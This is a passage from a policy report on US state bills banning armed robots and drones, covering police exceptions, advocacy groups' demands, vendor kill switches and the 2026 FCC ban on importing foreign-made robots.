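Other states have made less progress. California's legislature passed a ban in 2024 with no opposing votes, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) explains that Newsom thought the ban would restrict useful police robots too much. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would prohibit armed robots and drones, and went to a committee in January 2025. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* mentions a proposal in Montana that would also apply to the police.

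Robot makers have lobbied for these bans. Mintz reports that Boston Dynamics testified for the Massachusetts bill in July 2025, and the company's head of policy, Brendan Schulman, has called the House version a "common sense framework". Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024) describes the makers' support as part of a public-relations battle against people whose videos of armed robots get millions of views. The ban would benefit the companies because it would punish customers who embarrass them without requiring the companies to build a detector or a lock.

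### Would a ban stop anyone?

Gun-rights commentators doubt that banning armed robots would help. Bearing Arms' *Massachusetts Lawmakers Taking Brave Steps to Deal With Non-Issue of Armed Drones* (2026) argues that nobody seems to have committed a crime with a home-made armed drone in the US, and that a person who wants to kill somebody will ignore one more law. The second point is fair within limits, since a ban won't deter a murderer who already risks life in prison.

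The first is weaker. Winchester News (2026) mentions a Tennessee man arrested in November 2024 as he prepared to attack an electricity substation with a bomb on a drone, and an Arizona teenager sentenced in May 2026 for planning a similar attack on a Pride parade. Both plots failed, so they don't appear in a list of completed crimes.

These cases also show how police find such people. In the Tennessee case, the FBI had an informant and undercover agents in contact with the suspect. Restrictions in the drone played no part, and prosecutors used existing laws on explosives and terrorism rather than the ban on arming drones. A state ban would therefore add little when investigators already have proof of a planned attack.

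The Massachusetts bill would add more when police have no evidence of what an owner meant to do. If they found a robot dog with a rifle bolted to it in somebody's garage, for example, knowingly possessing it would be enough to break the law. The federal ban on armed drones covers only operating the aircraft, so it would not apply to possession alone.

The bans would probably also discourage people who arm robots for fun, because they have something to lose and many identify themselves by posting videos. A criminal law can reach them without causing false alarms on other people's robots. But nobody enforces it until somebody sees the weapon, which could be after the first shot if the attacker is careful.

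### Police robots

Many of the exceptions in these laws are for the police. The Massachusetts House bill would let officers use armed robots to destroy explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They would need a warrant wherever an officer entering in person would, and each agency would have to report all uses to the state every three months.

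Police can also turn a general-purpose robot into a weapon without any special equipment. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman by sending in a bomb-disposal robot with an explosive charge. The robot carried the charge to a place that was dangerous for people, which is the kind of task it was built for.

In late November 2026, EFF warned in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) that no laws protect city residents across the US from police who start using armed drones and robots. In June, EFF had said that a ban should cover both drones and robots, since a rule about only one would leave the other unrestricted. It also wants the ban to prohibit all bodily harm, including lethal force, pepper spray, rubber bullets, tasers and deliberate collisions, and to stop cities and states from buying armed machines.

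A ban on public purchases would be the easiest of these rules to enforce, because purchases leave contracts and invoices. Enforcing a ban on use requires finding out what officers did with the robot, and the officers themselves would often be the main witnesses. Published reports and the right to sue therefore matter more here than for private owners.

EFF is particularly worried about "less lethal" weapons because legislatures have passed exceptions for them before. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a North Dakota bill began as a complete ban on armed police drones, but a lobbyist had it amended to allow less lethal weapons. Campus Guardian Angel, a company whose drones can crash into an attacker or spray irritants, planned to begin trials in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026.

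EFF also argues that, without laws, manufacturers largely decide the limits on police drones. It cites Adam Bry, the head of Skydio, an American drone maker that supplies many US police forces. Bry said in a podcast that the company had been wrong to suggest it would prevent the military from arming its drones. He now considers such bans by manufacturers "ultimately misguided". A vendor can drop such a rule, as DJI did with its geofence.

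The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has called for a moratorium on police robots that use any force. It also proposes requiring vendors to be able to disable robots, or particular features, when an agency breaks the law or the terms of service. This would work better on police forces than on private owners, because police forces buy openly and are unlikely to re-flash a robot to escape the supplier's control. But it would have the drawbacks of any remote kill switch, and the vendor would have to use it against one of its best customers.

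### The US import restrictions

On July 28, 2026, the FCC approved a ban on imports of new humanoid and four-legged robots. It had restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025. TechSpot's *The US just banned Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters* (2026) reports that the FCC named no country but that Chinese makers such as Unitree would suffer most. Companies can ask for waivers and will probably have a better chance of getting them if they plan to move production to the US.

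The FCC gave security and supply chains as its reasons for the ban. It said that the robots could collect data for surveillance or foreign intelligence, and that someone might control them remotely. It did not mention customers who mount guns on the robots. The ban covers only models that the FCC had not yet authorised, so it does not affect robots that people already own or older models already approved for sale. Techdirt argued in August that companies were finding the earlier drone ban trivially easy to get around.

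The ban could make arming a robot slightly more expensive if it keeps cheap new models out of the country. But its reasoning is also an argument against a persistent connection to the robot, which is the strongest control a vendor has after a sale. The FCC sees such a connection to a company in Hangzhou as a way for a foreign government to watch Americans or take over their machines.
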